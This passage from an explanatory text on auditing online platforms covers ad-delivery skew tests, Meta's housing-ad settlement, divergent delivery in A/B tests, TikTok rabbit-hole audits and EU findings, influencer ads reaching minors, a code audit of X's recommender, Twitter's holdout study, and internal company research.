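One of the LinkedIn tests shows how auditors decide whether a gap is larger than chance would produce. Women accounted for 233 of 474 views of the Domino's ad (49.2%) and 232 of 426 views of the Instacart ad (54.5%). Across both ads, the share was 465 ÷ 900 = 0.517. If LinkedIn treated the ads alike, the standard error of the difference would be

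√[0.517 × 0.483 × (1/474 + 1/426)] = 0.0334

The gap of 0.053 is 1.59 times the standard error, below the 1.96 times needed for significance at the 5% level, so this test found no significant skew.

LinkedIn's result does not rule out a skew. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about −1 to +12 percentage points, and the same percentages with twice as many views would have been significant. For more than 40% of the views of these ads, LinkedIn also withheld the location, which Imana and colleagues used to infer sex. The formula treats every view as independent, although one person may account for several. Facebook's results for the sales jobs are much clearer, with gaps at least 11 times the standard error.

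### The settlement with Meta

The US Department of Justice sued Meta in June 2022, alleging that its delivery of housing ads relied partly on characteristics such as race and sex. Meta settled at once. According to the department's summary of the case, it paid $115,054, the maximum civil penalty under the Fair Housing Act. Meta's promise to change how it delivers housing ads mattered far more than the penalty, which was small for a company of its size.

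The result was the Variance Reduction System, which compares the people who could have seen an ad with those who did. "Variance" here is not the usual statistical measure. It is the share of views that Meta would have to move from one group to another to make the two audiences match:

variance = ½ × the sum over groups of |eligible share − actual share|

If men make up 50% of the eligible audience but 40% of the actual audience, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1, or 10%. The eligible shares are weighted by how many ads of any kind each person has recently seen.

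When an ad's audience shifts away from one group, the system changes the advertiser's bids to win more auctions for that group or fewer for the other. The software that adjusts the bids does not receive any individual's sex or race. But *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) points out that if the system achieves its goal, the outcome is the same as if it had used those traits directly.

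Under the agreement announced in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement*, Meta had until the end of 2023 to bring variance to 10% or less for 91.7% of housing ads by sex and 81% by estimated race. A court would oversee compliance until 27 June 2026, and Guidehouse, a consulting firm, would check the results.

In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) find that Guidehouse's check on Meta is weak. Guidehouse, which Meta pays, recalculates the variance from totals that Meta supplies and runs no ads of its own. Guidehouse could catch an error in Meta's arithmetic but would have trouble catching one in the underlying figures.

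The targets also leave gaps. They count views instead of people, so an ad shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as perfectly balanced. They also count every ad equally, however many views it gets. In a sample of about 33,000 political ads, the 19% with the most views received 79% of all views. If housing ads are similar, Meta could meet the target for race while leaving most views uncorrected, though the researchers do not show that it has done this.

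### Whether the skew persists

To test the system from outside, Imana and colleagues ran each ad twice, once declared as a housing ad, which switches the correction on, and once undeclared. They used ads for other things, such as golf and a hair product, because Meta may reject undeclared housing ads. They measured variance by race in 18 of the 36 pairs. In all 18, it was above 10% without the correction and below 10% with it. Variance by sex was mostly small even without the correction.

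This is good evidence that the system changes who sees an ad, but weaker evidence that it makes the actual audience match the eligible one. The researchers could not see Meta's figures for the eligible audience, so they estimated them by averaging the audiences of the corrected ads. If those audiences were similar to one another, the corrected ads would look accurate even if they all differed from Meta's figures.

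The correction also reduced the number of people ads reached by 9.82% on average and raised the advertiser's cost per person reached by 12.02%. In four of six tests with the hair product ad, both groups being compared saw less of it, which philosophers call levelling down. The researchers showed this was avoidable by dividing the same budget equally among four separate campaigns, for Black men, Black women, white men and white women, which nearly always reached more people in every group than Meta's system did.

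Meta has voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads, for which the settlement sets no targets, but it seems to reduce skew much less there. The hair product ad reached an audience that was 43–44% Black when declared as a housing ad, 55–60% when declared as a job or credit ad, and 60–65% when undeclared. This evidence is preliminary because it comes from one ad tested on three audiences, but it suggests that substantial skew persisted in job ads after Meta had largely corrected it in housing ads.

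European equality bodies have since ruled on Facebook's job ads. In February 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Meta had discriminated indirectly by sex and should have monitored and adjusted its algorithm, according to Dotto's *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*. Indirect discrimination concerns the effect of a practice, so the complainants did not have to prove that Meta intended to discriminate.

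The evidence came from the campaign group Global Witness, which had paid to run ads for real vacancies with neutral wording and pictures. Berty Bannor, a lawyer for the Dutch complainants, says in Anadolu Ajansı's *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi* (2026) that Facebook showed ads for electricians and mechanics mainly to men, and ads for teachers and hairdressers mainly to women. Delivery also differed by age in the tests, but the institute did not find age discrimination. Meta argued that the Netherlands had no jurisdiction over it.

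In October 2025, France's rights watchdog, the Défenseur des droits, also found indirect sex discrimination and gave Meta three months to fix it. Meta rejected the ruling (Reuters, *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm*, 2025). Both cases arose from tests done several years earlier, so they show more about how equality law applies to ad delivery than about how skewed Facebook's job ads are in 2026.

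### When an A/B test compares two audiences

Selective delivery also undermines the A/B tests that platforms offer to advertisers. These tests randomly divide users into two groups, each eligible to see one of two ads. But the platform then chooses who in each group sees the ad, and it chooses different kinds of people for different ads. *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong* (Braun and Schwartz, 2024) calls this divergent delivery. It does not arise in the same way when a platform tests its own feed, because everyone in a group can get the assigned version.

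Suppose a bicycle shop tests an ad about speed against one about price:

| | Clicks by keen cyclists | Clicks by other people | Keen cyclists among viewers | Overall clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed ad | 4% | 1% | 80% | 3.4% |
| Price ad | 5% | 2% | 20% | 2.6% |

The speed ad wins overall, although the price ad does better with each kind of person. The shop may still be right to use the speed ad on this platform, because the platform will probably keep selecting who sees each ad in the same way. But the shop would be wrong to choose a slogan for its window based on this result, and a psychologist would be wrong to conclude that speed is the more persuasive message.

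Researchers often make this mistake, which is the subject of *On the persistent mischaracterization of Google and Facebook A/B tests* (Boegershausen, Cornil and colleagues, 2025). Checking that the two audiences match in age and sex is not enough, because the platform also selects people by traits it does not report.

Burtch, Moakler and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic. In *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments*, they conclude from large datasets that advertisers can reduce the problem enough to compare ads meaningfully. The Advertising Research Foundation suggests doing this through their choice of targeting, budgets, bidding and placements. Burtch and colleagues also find that Meta's "Lift" tests give valid causal results. The tests compare people eligible to see an ad with a random group that cannot see it, so selection within the eligible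 group does not bias the comparison. However, a Lift test measures an ad's effect on the people Meta picks to see it. Researchers who want to know which of two messages works better on the same people still need to control who sees each one.

A paired-ad audit measures divergent delivery, so its comparison of who saw each ad remains valid. Comparing how viewers reacted is less reliable. The women Facebook picks for a lumberjack ad are probably unusually likely to click on it, so their click rate is a poor estimate of how interested women in general would be.

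When Ali and colleagues swapped the pictures on a bodybuilding ad and a cosmetics ad that were already running, the proportions of men and women shown each ad reversed within an hour, while each sex's click rates barely changed. They inferred that users' reactions had probably not caused the reversal. But Facebook was by then showing the ads to different men and women, so click rates could have stayed steady even if people's reactions had changed. The test with transparent pictures is stronger evidence because it does not depend on click rates.

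## Detecting harmful content loops and risks to minors

An auditor can check whether a job ad reaches mostly men by counting the men who saw it. But an auditor who suspects that TikTok is bad for teenagers' mental health has nothing specific to count, and hardly any result could prove the suspicion wrong. The auditor has to narrow it considerably before testing it.

### From a worry to a test

The risk scenarios of Meßmer and Degeling do this narrowing. In their process, the auditor first studies the platform and decides who should take part, then writes the scenarios, chooses measurements, and finally reports the results in a form that others can reproduce. A broad risk such as harm to mental well-being often yields several scenarios, so the auditor has to pick the most important ones. One for TikTok might read:

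- Person affected: a 13-year-old in low mood who lingers on sad videos.
- Harm: a feed in which depressive videos crowd out everything else.
- Part of the platform: the recommender behind the "For You" feed, as distinct from search or messages.
- Wider consequence: more depression among teenagers.
- Measurement: the share of depressive videos in the next 200 recommendations, compared with the share for an account of the same age that watched only neutral videos.

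This comparison can disprove the suspicion. If both accounts receive about the same share of sad videos, the recommender is not responding to the lingering. The auditor also doesn't need to decide how many sad videos are too many, although anyone acting on the result would. The comparison does not test the wider consequence.

### Rabbit-hole tests

In the simplest test for a harmful content loop, the auditor opens a new account with a teenager's date of birth, lingers on content about one theme, skips everything else, and records the theme's share of the feed over time. Amnesty International ran this test in 2023, and within 20 minutes more than half of the recommended videos were about mental health struggles.

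Amnesty International's *Dragged Into the Rabbit Hole* (2025) describes three French accounts used in July and August 2025. Their first 20 minutes were similar. The researcher watched videos about sadness or mental health twice and continued for three to four hours, in hour-long sessions on different days. Two accounts received videos expressing suicidal thoughts within 45 minutes, and all three did within three hours. In the third or fourth hour, both accounts registered as girls received videos that mentioned or alluded to specific suicide methods.

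Three accounts run by hand cannot show how strongly the feed responds to a given amount of watching, so the researchers cloned one of them. They exported its watch history, and new accounts on real phones replayed the first 150, 200, 250, 300 or 393 videos, each for as long as the original account had watched it. After waiting 30 minutes, the researchers collected 201 recommendations per account without watching or skipping any, to avoid altering the feed. They used 12 accounts in all, including some that had watched only harmless videos.

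When sad or depressive videos made up 4.9% of the replayed history, they made up almost 13% of the recommendations, rising to 16% when they were 7.6% of the history. Watching videos about self-harm also led to more of them being recommended, but the effect was weaker.

Amnesty describes the first result as more than doubling the original share, which probably exaggerates the recommender's response. The 4.9% appears to be a share of everything in the history, including videos the account skipped, so it greatly understates the signal an account gives by watching sad videos twice and skipping most others. The upward trend across the five histories is more informative, though imprecise. With 402 recommendations per history, a share of 13% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 10% to 16%, so the step from 13% to 16% could be due to chance.

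The sad videos had fewer views and comments than the harmless ones. This suggests that TikTok picked them for these accounts rather than simply passing on popular material.

Cloning measures only one turn of the feedback loop, because the accounts stop responding once the researchers start collecting data. Sad and self-harm videos together never exceeded 21.4% of the cloned accounts' recommendations. The manual accounts' feeds became much darker, which may be partly because those accounts went through the loop many times. Amnesty gives two other reasons for the difference: some of the original videos had disappeared before the replay, and a real user's phone may send TikTok more information than the automated setup did.

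### Objections to scripted teenagers

Platforms object that such tests do not reflect how their systems treat real people. When Global Witness reported a political skew in TikTok's feed, the company blamed "flawed methodology", according to Brussels Signal's *Flawed methods or right wing tilt* (2025). Academic auditors partly agree. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* describes simulated behaviour as often "very artificial and unrealistic".

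Amnesty does not claim that its manual accounts behaved like typical users. A teenager in low mood probably also watches football and cooking videos to the end, and TikTok's recommendations would reflect those too. Cloning only partly solves this problem, because the cloned history came from a researcher following a rule. Replaying histories donated by real teenagers would solve it better, but few people donate, and minors would normally need their parents' consent.

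Realism matters less for other audit designs. In *AutoLike* (2025), an algorithm learns by trial and error which actions, such as liking or watching, most efficiently steer a feed towards a chosen topic and mood. This can show how few actions are needed to fill a feed with sad videos about mental health. The result is a worst case, so it is a poor guide to the average teenager's feed.

*When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026) tests TikTok's user controls on cloned accounts. The researchers copy accounts from the same initial run so that they can compare different controls on the copies. Because the copies share the same artificial history, that history cannot explain a difference between them. The researchers add that even a detectable change may fall short of what a user expects after pressing "not interested".

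Platforms also object to broad definitions of harm. At the inquest into the death of Molly Russell, a British 14-year-old, a Meta spokesperson called the posts she had seen on Instagram "nuanced and complicated" and said that people with suicidal thoughts should be able to express themselves online. This is a reasonable objection to Amnesty's 2023 figure, which included everything related to mental health struggles and so could include helpful videos. The 2025 cloning test used narrower categories, and the researchers counted a video as sad only if reviewers agreed that it was. But narrower categories don't resolve the dispute, because the alleged harm comes from repetition rather than any single post.

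### Three sets of preliminary findings against TikTok

The European Commission can demand internal documents, so it depends less on test accounts than Amnesty does. In 2026 it issued three sets of preliminary findings against TikTok under the DSA. None is a final decision, and TikTok can examine the evidence and respond. If the Commission confirms a breach, it can fine TikTok up to 6% of its global annual turnover.

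In its February findings on addictive design, the European Commission said that TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often users open it. It also found the screen-time tools too easy to dismiss. The Commission drew on TikTok's risk assessments, internal data and answers to questions, along with published research and interviews with experts in fields such as behavioural addiction.

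The Commission's press release on addictive design does not name the DSA articles at issue, but Verfassungsblog (2026) links the alleged breach to Articles 34 and 35, which require large platforms to assess and reduce systemic risks, and to Article 28, which protects minors. Daher (2026) reports in *TikTok to challenge “categorically false” DSA addictive design findings* that TikTok rejected the findings.

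The July findings concern minors' account settings and the duty to give minors a high level of privacy, safety and security. *Commission preliminary finds TikTok in breach of Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026) reports that minors can make their accounts public, which may let even people without a TikTok account see their videos. TikTok can also recommend the videos of 16- and 17-year-olds to any user. The Commission based its case largely on the settings themselves, which it compared with its guidelines on protecting minors. *TikTok faces EU preliminary findings over minors' account settings* (Tar, 2026) reports TikTok's reply that teen accounts already have more than 50 privacy and safety features, but a count of features does not show who can see the videos.

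The November findings, on rabbit holes, are based on Articles 34 and 35. The Commission examined TikTok's documents, the 20,000 videos and the company's remedies. Martin reports that the Commission concluded that TikTok's "dispersion" system, which is supposed to break up runs of similar videos, is ineffective. Refreshing the feed helps only briefly, and pressing "not interested" stops working after a while. The Commission has kept its test methods secret so that platforms cannot game them, which is sensible but prevents outsiders from checking how often the remedies fail.

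TikTok's risk assessment partly supports the Commission's case. Isola explains that the company rated the risk remaining after its safeguards as "medium", drawing on how many videos it had removed for breaking its rules on self-harm, suicide and dangerous challenges. But dispersion deals with videos that break no rule, so the number of removals is no evidence that it works. TikTok also measured its user controls by how many people adopted them, which doesn't show whether the controls changed anyone's feed.

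TikTok called the November findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and said they misrepresented how the platform works (Chan, 2026, *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*). The Commission wants TikTok to stop relying on viewing time and give more weight to what users say they want. In September, the Commission had also proposed the KIDS Act, which would stop platforms from choosing children's recommendations based solely on engagement.

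Articles 34 and 35 are about risks, so the Commission has to show that TikTok assessed a foreseeable risk badly or did too little about it, but not that the feed made any particular teenager ill.

### Ads that the law does not count as ads

The DSA also bans platforms from using profiling to select ads for users they know to be minors, but its definition of an ad covers only content that somebody pays the platform to promote. If a make-up brand pays an influencer to praise a lipstick, the ban doesn't cover the video because the money went to the influencer.

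In *The DSA's Blind Spot*, Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues (2026) adapted the paired-ad method to compare minors' accounts with adults' accounts. Each pair had one account aged 16 or 17 and one aged 20 or 21, with the same sex, interest and location in Germany. For ten days in December 2025, both accounts scrolled through TikTok's website at the same time for an hour a day, and watched, liked and bookmarked only videos that matched their interest.

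A model that can interpret images then sorted the 7,095 recommended videos and classed 1,346 as advertising. Formal ads were those bought from TikTok. Creators' ads were videos promoting a brand without payment to TikTok, whether or not the creator had labelled them. The researchers measured personalisation as

profiling effect = share of an account's ads that match its interest − share of ads on that topic among accounts of the same age with other interests

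The 16-year-old interested in beauty saw 148 creators' ads, of which 136 (91.9%) were about beauty. The other two minors saw 89, of which 5 (5.6%) were about beauty. The profiling effect, the difference between these shares, was 86.3 percentage points.

| Interest and age | Formal ads seen | Profiling effect, formal ads (points) | Creators' ads seen | Profiling effect, creators' ads (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
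| Beauty, 16 | 21 | −23.8 | 148 | +86.3 |
| Beauty, 21 | 6 | +16.4 | 240 | +60.5 |
| Fitness, 17 | 0 | none seen | 45 | +83.7 |
| Fitness, 20 | 301 | +10.4 | 233 | +67.2 |
| Gaming, 16 | 7 | +33.3 | 44 | +93.2 |
| Gaming, 21 | 208 | +14.4 | 93 | +87.3 |

The minors saw 28 formal ads in total, and the adults saw 515. Solarova and colleagues conclude that TikTok complies with the ban on profiled formal ads, but that minors still receive highly personalised commercial content. The evidence for compliance is weak, because 28 ads are too few to rule out profiling. The finding about personalised commercial content is much better supported, because it rests on 237 creators' ads and a large effect for every minor.

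The effect for creators' ads was also large for adults, so it does not show that TikTok singles out minors. We would expect this effect if TikTok recommends a creator's paid video the same way as any other. An account that bookmarks only gaming videos gets more gaming videos, including paid ones. This makes the gap in the law harder for regulators to close, since banning the profiling of such ads would mean treating them differently from the rest of the feed.

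To do that, TikTok would have to recognise the ads. Creators had labelled only 14 of the 237 ads that the minors saw. The researchers identified the others from signs such as discount codes and product endorsements, and human checkers agreed with the model's choice of category for about nine videos in ten. But neither the model nor the checkers could see whether a creator had been paid, so some of the videos counted as ads were presumably unpaid.

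### From exposure to damage

Solarova and colleagues used a computer program to simulate a 16-year-old girl, and they describe the stream of beauty ads it received as a "documented harm pathway". The evidence of harm comes from other studies of body image, because a simulated user can't show how the ads affect a real girl. Rabbit-hole tests also use test accounts, so they can't measure whether content worsens a person's mood.

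Surveying real teenagers would not solve this problem by itself, because those who were already sad would linger on sad videos and get sadder feeds. Asking people about the cause is not much better. In a 2024 poll of 1,000 French people aged 13 to 25, commissioned by Amnesty International, 58% said that disturbing content on social networks affected them, for instance by making them sad. They may be right, but people sometimes misjudge what has changed their mood.

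Investigators can learn more from a single case because they can examine one person's history closely. A British coroner found that social media had contributed to Molly Russell's death by suicide. Roughly 13% of the 16,000 Instagram posts she viewed in her last six months, or about 11 a day, related to suicide, depression or self-harm. Amnesty cites the case to argue that even rates lower than those in its tests can contribute to harm. But nobody knows how many teenagers have seen as much of this material without coming to harm, so researchers cannot tell from one death at what level a feed becomes dangerous.

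Experiments that randomly assign people to use a platform less can measure an average effect. In 2018, a team led by the economist Hunt Allcott paid American adults to deactivate Facebook for four weeks, which improved an index of their well-being by about 0.09 standard deviations. In a larger experiment before the 2020 election, with about 35,000 users, taking six weeks off instead of one improved emotional state by 0.06 standard deviations for Facebook users and 0.04 for Instagram users.

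Moving hostile posts down X feeds also had a modest effect on sadness, and hiding like counts on Instagram had a modest effect on negative social comparison. None of these experiments tested how repeated recommendations of harmful content affect a teenager. The deactivation studies recruited adults, and leaving a platform removes friends' news and everything else along with any depressive posts.

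As in A/B tests, a small average effect can hide serious harm to a few people. If runs of sad videos lowered the well-being of 3% of teenagers by a full standard deviation and did nothing to the rest, the average would fall by only 0.03 standard deviations. An experiment would need about 17,000 teenagers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that. If it instead recruited teenagers already in low mood, and 30% of them were susceptible, the average effect would be 0.3 standard deviations and about 175 per group would be enough.

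No ethics board would let researchers fill these teenagers' feeds with depressive videos, but researchers could randomly assign some of them to a feed that breaks up runs of such videos. TikTok has already done something similar by withholding its safeguard from a control group. According to Martin, this group included Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. His death alone does not establish whether the safeguard would have helped him. TikTok might learn whether the safeguard helps teenagers in general by comparing the two groups, but the company would need data on how they felt as well as what they watched.

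## Auditing source code and internal company data

Only TikTok knows which users went without its safeguard, so only TikTok can compare them with those who had it. Outsiders have a similar problem explaining what they find. For example, they could measure the political skew in TikTok's feed during the 2024 US election but not determine its cause.

Evidence from inside a company can help identify causes. Source code contains the rules a recommender uses to select and order posts, while weights and other settings determine how much each rule affects the result. Records of past experiments show what happened when the company changed something.

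Researchers rarely get access to platforms' source code or internal data. Urman, Makhortykh and Hannak (2024), in *WEIRD Audits?*, surveyed 176 peer-reviewed audits of online platforms. Most collected a platform's output from outside, by scraping or with the help of volunteers. Three were experiments led by the platforms (Alibaba, LinkedIn and Twitter). Only one examined source code, and it studied open-source news apps, whose code is public.

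### Reading X's code backwards

In November 2026, Bekavac and Mayer published an audit of the recommender code that X had released voluntarily, in the version of September 2025. The release has about 615,000 lines. Reading them all would take far too long, and it would still miss the settings that X stores elsewhere. The researchers therefore started with the finished feed and traced each decision back to the code and data behind it, in five steps:

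1. They listed the parts to inspect, using X's help pages and posts by its executives and engineers. These statements only guided the search, and the researchers checked every claim against the code.
2. They opened the code that assembles the "For You" feed and looked for the places where it uses each part.
3. They checked whether the current feed can reach the part at all. If it couldn't, they set the part aside.
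4. They followed each signal to its origin, until they either found an explanation in the published code or the trail led out of the release.
5. They graded each part by how much of it an outsider can inspect, and recorded every missing piece.

The third step matters because X left old code in place when it rebuilt the feed. For example, a 2023 rule let posts by paying accounts reach people who didn't follow them, even if nobody in the reader's network had liked the post or followed its author. The rule is still in the release, but the 2025 feed never uses it. An auditor who skipped this step could wrongly accuse X of still granting that privilege. Bekavac and Mayer found 36 references to undefined settings in such leftover code, which would otherwise have looked like missing pieces of the current system.

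They used four grades:

| Grade | What an outsider can see | Example from X's code |
|---|---|---|
| I: fully inspectable | The rule and its values | The formula that puts an account's reputation on a scale from 0 to 100 |
| II: parameter-dependent | The rule, but not the values X uses | The factor that lowers the scores of posts from accounts the reader doesn't follow |
| III: interface only | The result that comes back from another system, but not how that system produced it | The part that attaches labels from Grok, X's large language model |
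| IV: opaque | Only a name | The table of "evergreen" posts, which X selects for extra distribution |

### A reply's path to the feed

To illustrate the grades, Bekavac and Mayer traced one post through the code. The post is a reply by someone who pays for X's blue checkmark, and the system is evaluating whether to show it to a reader who doesn't follow that person.

X gathers about 1,700 candidate posts for each feed. The reply enters through a service that merges about 35 sources of posts by accounts the reader doesn't follow, and unreleased settings determine which sources are active. The system then drops the reply if it is more than 48 hours old, a duplicate, or something the reader has already seen, and an outsider can fully inspect these filtering rules.

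Next, the system attaches information to the reply, including the author's checkmark and an estimate of how well the post suits the reader. If X has switched on the Grok layer, the system also attaches Grok's labels. All this information comes from services that X did not publish.

A model called Navi then predicts the probabilities of 15 kinds of engagement, and the system combines them in a weighted sum. It multiplies the result by 0.75 because the reader doesn't follow the author, and by 0.75 again because the post is a reply:

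0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625

The reply keeps about 56% of its score, so, all else being equal, it would need an initial score about 1.78 times as high (1 ÷ 0.5625) to match an original post from an account the reader follows. But 0.75 is the default in the code, and X can change it while the system is running. If X set both factors to 0.9, the reply would keep 81% of its score, and an outsider would not know this from reading the released code.

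Up to four filters can then remove posts that Grok has labelled as spam, gore, violent content or adult content. Finally, the system mixes the remaining posts with advertisements and suggested accounts to follow.

It remains unclear whether paying for the checkmark helps the reply. In March 2023, the code multiplied the scores of paying authors by 4 for readers who followed them and by 2 for everyone else. Bekavac and Mayer found that these boosts were gone by 2025, but Navi still receives the checkmark as an input, so it may have learned to score paying authors higher or lower. An auditor could find out by running the model on the same post with and without the checkmark, but would need access to the model.

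### What the release leaves out

Bekavac and Mayer counted 13 "dead-ends", pieces that the running code depends on but that X did not publish:

| Kind of gap | Missing pieces |
|---|---|
| Models and computed scores | Navi; Phoenix, an alternative ranking model; the services that estimate how well posts match a reader's interests; the data and settings behind reputation scores |
| Grok's labels | The model and its instructions; the definitions of the labels; the key to its numbered topics |
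| Lists and code kept elsewhere | The process that selects evergreen posts; the index of evergreen videos; the source of the gold, grey and legacy checkmarks; the product behind the feed's video carousel |
| Settings | The values of the 30 ranking weights; the switches that turn Grok's labels, Phoenix and other parts on or off |

Nobody outside X can tell which behaviour the recommender rewards without knowing the ranking weights. All 30 weights default to 0.0 in the code, which would give every post a score of zero, so the real values must come from somewhere else.

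The release gives the range that each weight must stay within, but 22 of the 30 ranges run from −10,000 to 10,000, so a reader of the code can't tell whether those actions count for or against a post. Five weights for time spent on a post can't be negative, and three others, including the one for reporting a post, can't be positive. The published code is consistent with both a feed that ignores replies and one that rewards arguments by counting a reply as 27 likes, as Twitter's did in 2023.

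The code has room for 13 Grok labels per post, such as "slop" and "low quality", but it doesn't define them. If Grok tended to label posts in one dialect or with one political view as low quality, an auditor could not discover this from the release. A label's name is also weak evidence of what it covers. Bekavac and Mayer mention a "safety blocklist" in Muse, Meta's personal AI agent, that included the websites of the BBC and the New York Times.

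Another of Grok's labels records a post's political inclination. According to a comment in the code, the label doesn't affect recommendations, and the researchers found nothing in the release that contradicts this. However, a setting that is off by default can log how many left-wing, right-wing and neutral posts each reader received. The code doesn't show whether X uses such logs for advertising or for training other models.

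Even if X published Grok and its instructions, an auditor could not always tell why a post disappeared, because a language model can label the same post differently on a second run. The auditor would also need the label each post first received, which X stores.

Some secrecy is reasonable, because spammers would benefit from knowing a spam filter's exact thresholds and companies have trade secrets. Bekavac and Mayer accept this but note that outsiders can't assess whether a particular omission is justified. They suggest using the 13 gaps as a list of what to request from the company.

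A more basic limit of code audits is that outsiders cannot confirm that X runs the code it released, so an audit may not describe the actual feed. Elon Musk said in 2023 that the algorithm would change every 24 to 48 hours, but by the time of the audit the repository had received only two substantial updates since launch.

In January 2026, X put a rewritten recommender in a separate repository, which Bekavac and Mayer did not analyse. heise's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm* reports that a model based on Grok now does most of what the old hand-written rules did, and that X again withheld the weights, the model's internal parameters and the training data. Some of this may have changed since, as X (2026) describes an update of 15 May that lets outsiders run the whole process, and the title of *A Like Is Worth 0.5* gives a weight for likes. An auditor with a running version can change one thing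 about a post and see how its score changes. The result would apply to the real feed only if X used the same model there.

### Twitter's holdout group

A recommender's effect on the feeds of millions of people depends partly on what they post and how they react, so even complete code would not show it. Companies can measure this effect with a holdout group. When Twitter began to rank its home feed by algorithm in 2016, it randomly chose 1% of all users to keep the old chronological feed.

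Huszár, Hardt and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, used this group to test whether the ranking favoured one political side. The holdout group had nearly two million accounts active each day. The researchers compared it with a random 4% of users who had the ranked feed, and kept people in that group even if they temporarily switched the ranking off. They defined amplification as

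amplification = (share of the ranked group that saw the tweets ÷ share of the holdout group that saw them) − 1

A user counted as having seen a tweet if at least half of it was on the screen for half a second. If 10% of British users with the ranked feed saw a party's tweets on a given day, and 5% of those in the holdout group did, the amplification was 100%.

The study covered 3,634 accounts of national legislators in Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, Spain and the United States, from April to mid-August 2020. The ranking amplified all the major parties. In every country except Germany, where the difference was not significant, it amplified the main party of the right significantly more than the main party of the left. The gap was largest in Canada, where the ranking amplified the Conservatives by 167% and the Liberals by 43%. In Britain, the figures were 176% for the Conservatives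 and 112% for Labour.

Huszár and colleagues found no sign that the ranking favoured extremists, since parties of the far left and far right generally gained less than moderate ones. Whether a party was in government made no consistent difference. In a separate analysis of American news, the ranking amplified strongly right-leaning outlets slightly more than left-leaning ones, but the results varied depending on whose ratings of the outlets the team used.

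An individual politician's amplification was not significantly associated with their party. Parties can still differ in amplification because a party's reach depends on how much its politicians' audiences overlap. Suppose a party has two politicians, each seen by a different 100 people in the chronological feed and by 200 people in the ranked feed, so that each has an amplification of 100%. If the ranked feed shows them to 400 different people in total, the party's amplification is also 100%. If 100 people see both politicians, the party reaches only 300 people, and its amplification is 50%. Right-wing parties may therefore have been amplified more because their politicians' audiences overlapped less, even if the ranked feed did not favour individual right-wing politicians.

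The measurements are probably too low. People in the holdout group still saw what users with the ranked feed had chosen to retweet, a form of interference. They also received personalised suggestions elsewhere on Twitter, such as accounts to follow. Both would make the two groups' feeds more alike. Twitter had also used earlier differences between the groups to improve the ranking, so the experiment had changed the system under study.

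The study is still a good model for an audit. It used random assignment, a very large number of real users and a clear baseline, none of which an outsider could have arranged. Gauthier and colleagues later ran an experiment without X's help and also found that the algorithm amplified conservative posts more, though by then the company had a new owner and had changed its recommender.

But the researchers could not explain their finding. A holdout experiment compares the whole ranking system with no ranking, so it can't show which part of the system is responsible. Right-wing politicians may have written tweets that attracted more replies, or their followers may have used Twitter differently. When Twitter announced the results, it said the study had identified what was happening but not why, and that the company would need a root-cause analysis before deciding what to change.

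Twitter also argued that amplification is a problem only if it results from how the algorithm is built rather than how people interact with it. This distinction is hard to maintain for a system that ranks by predicted engagement. Users may send more angry replies to one party's tweets, but Twitter decided how much a reply should count.

Twitter could have looked for the cause by randomly assigning users to more groups and changing one part of the ranking for each group. For example, if the right's advantage had shrunk among users whose ranking gave less weight to replies, that weight would have been part of the cause. An auditor would need the code to know which parts to change and the experiment to measure the effect of each change.

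### Audits that companies run on themselves

A company doesn't have to wait until a product is in use. Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, set out a procedure for internal audits before launch. Most of the team worked at Google. They illustrate the procedure with an imaginary photo booth that takes a picture when the customer smiles:

1. Scoping. The auditors establish what the product is for and whom it might harm. At first, the worst outcome for the booth seems to be a dissatisfied customer.
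2. Mapping. They find out who built each part, interview the engineers and start a list of possible failures. One is that the booth may not work for autistic people, or for people from cultures where smiling for a photograph is less usual.
3. Artifact collection. They gather the documents on the model and its data, and have missing ones written. The records show that about 78% of the faces in the training data belong to people aged 45 or under.
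4. Testing. They try to make the product fail, then rate each risk by its likelihood and severity.
5. Reflection. They compare the results with the company's stated principles and agree on remedies with the engineers, such as collecting more varied pictures or asking customers to opt in. For a riskier product, they might recommend cancelling it.

An internal auditor of a feed could ask an engineer why a reply counts so much more than a like, and could object before the feed reached any user. The audit's written record would also help later auditors. Bekavac and Mayer had to reconstruct from X's code information that the second and third stages of an internal audit would have given them directly.

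The weakness of this procedure is that the company controls it from beginning to end. The company writes the principles that the auditors apply. The procedure doesn't cover how to choose which products to audit, and it doesn't require the company to publish the results or act on them. Raji and colleagues acknowledge that internal auditors share their employer's interests and that an audit can turn into reputation management. They see internal audits as only one part of a wider system of checks.

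### Company research that came out in court

Lawsuits in the United States have revealed some of what Meta did with its own research. One example is Project Mercury, which the company began in 2019. According to Morris, in *Allegations against Meta*, it was meant to study how apps affected polarisation, news consumption, well-being and daily social life. The project became public through a court filing by school districts suing Meta and other platforms.

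In 2020, Meta's researchers worked with the survey company Nielsen to study the effects of deactivating Facebook. According to internal documents quoted in Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025), people who stopped using Facebook for a week "reported lower feelings of depression ...". The court filing alleges that Meta then called off further work instead of publishing the findings, and decided internally that the "existing media narrative" about the company had tainted them. One staff member insisted that the study showed a causal effect on social comparison.

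Meta disputes this account. It says it ended the project because the methods were flawed and the results inconclusive, The American Bazaar reports.

Meta's concern that media coverage could bias participants' answers has some merit. There is no placebo for leaving Facebook, so participants know they have stopped using it, and those who have read that it is bad for them may expect to feel better and report that they do. But this objection applies to every deactivation experiment, including the published ones, and researchers can partly address it by asking participants beforehand what they expect. If Meta suspected this bias, it had good reason to run a better study.

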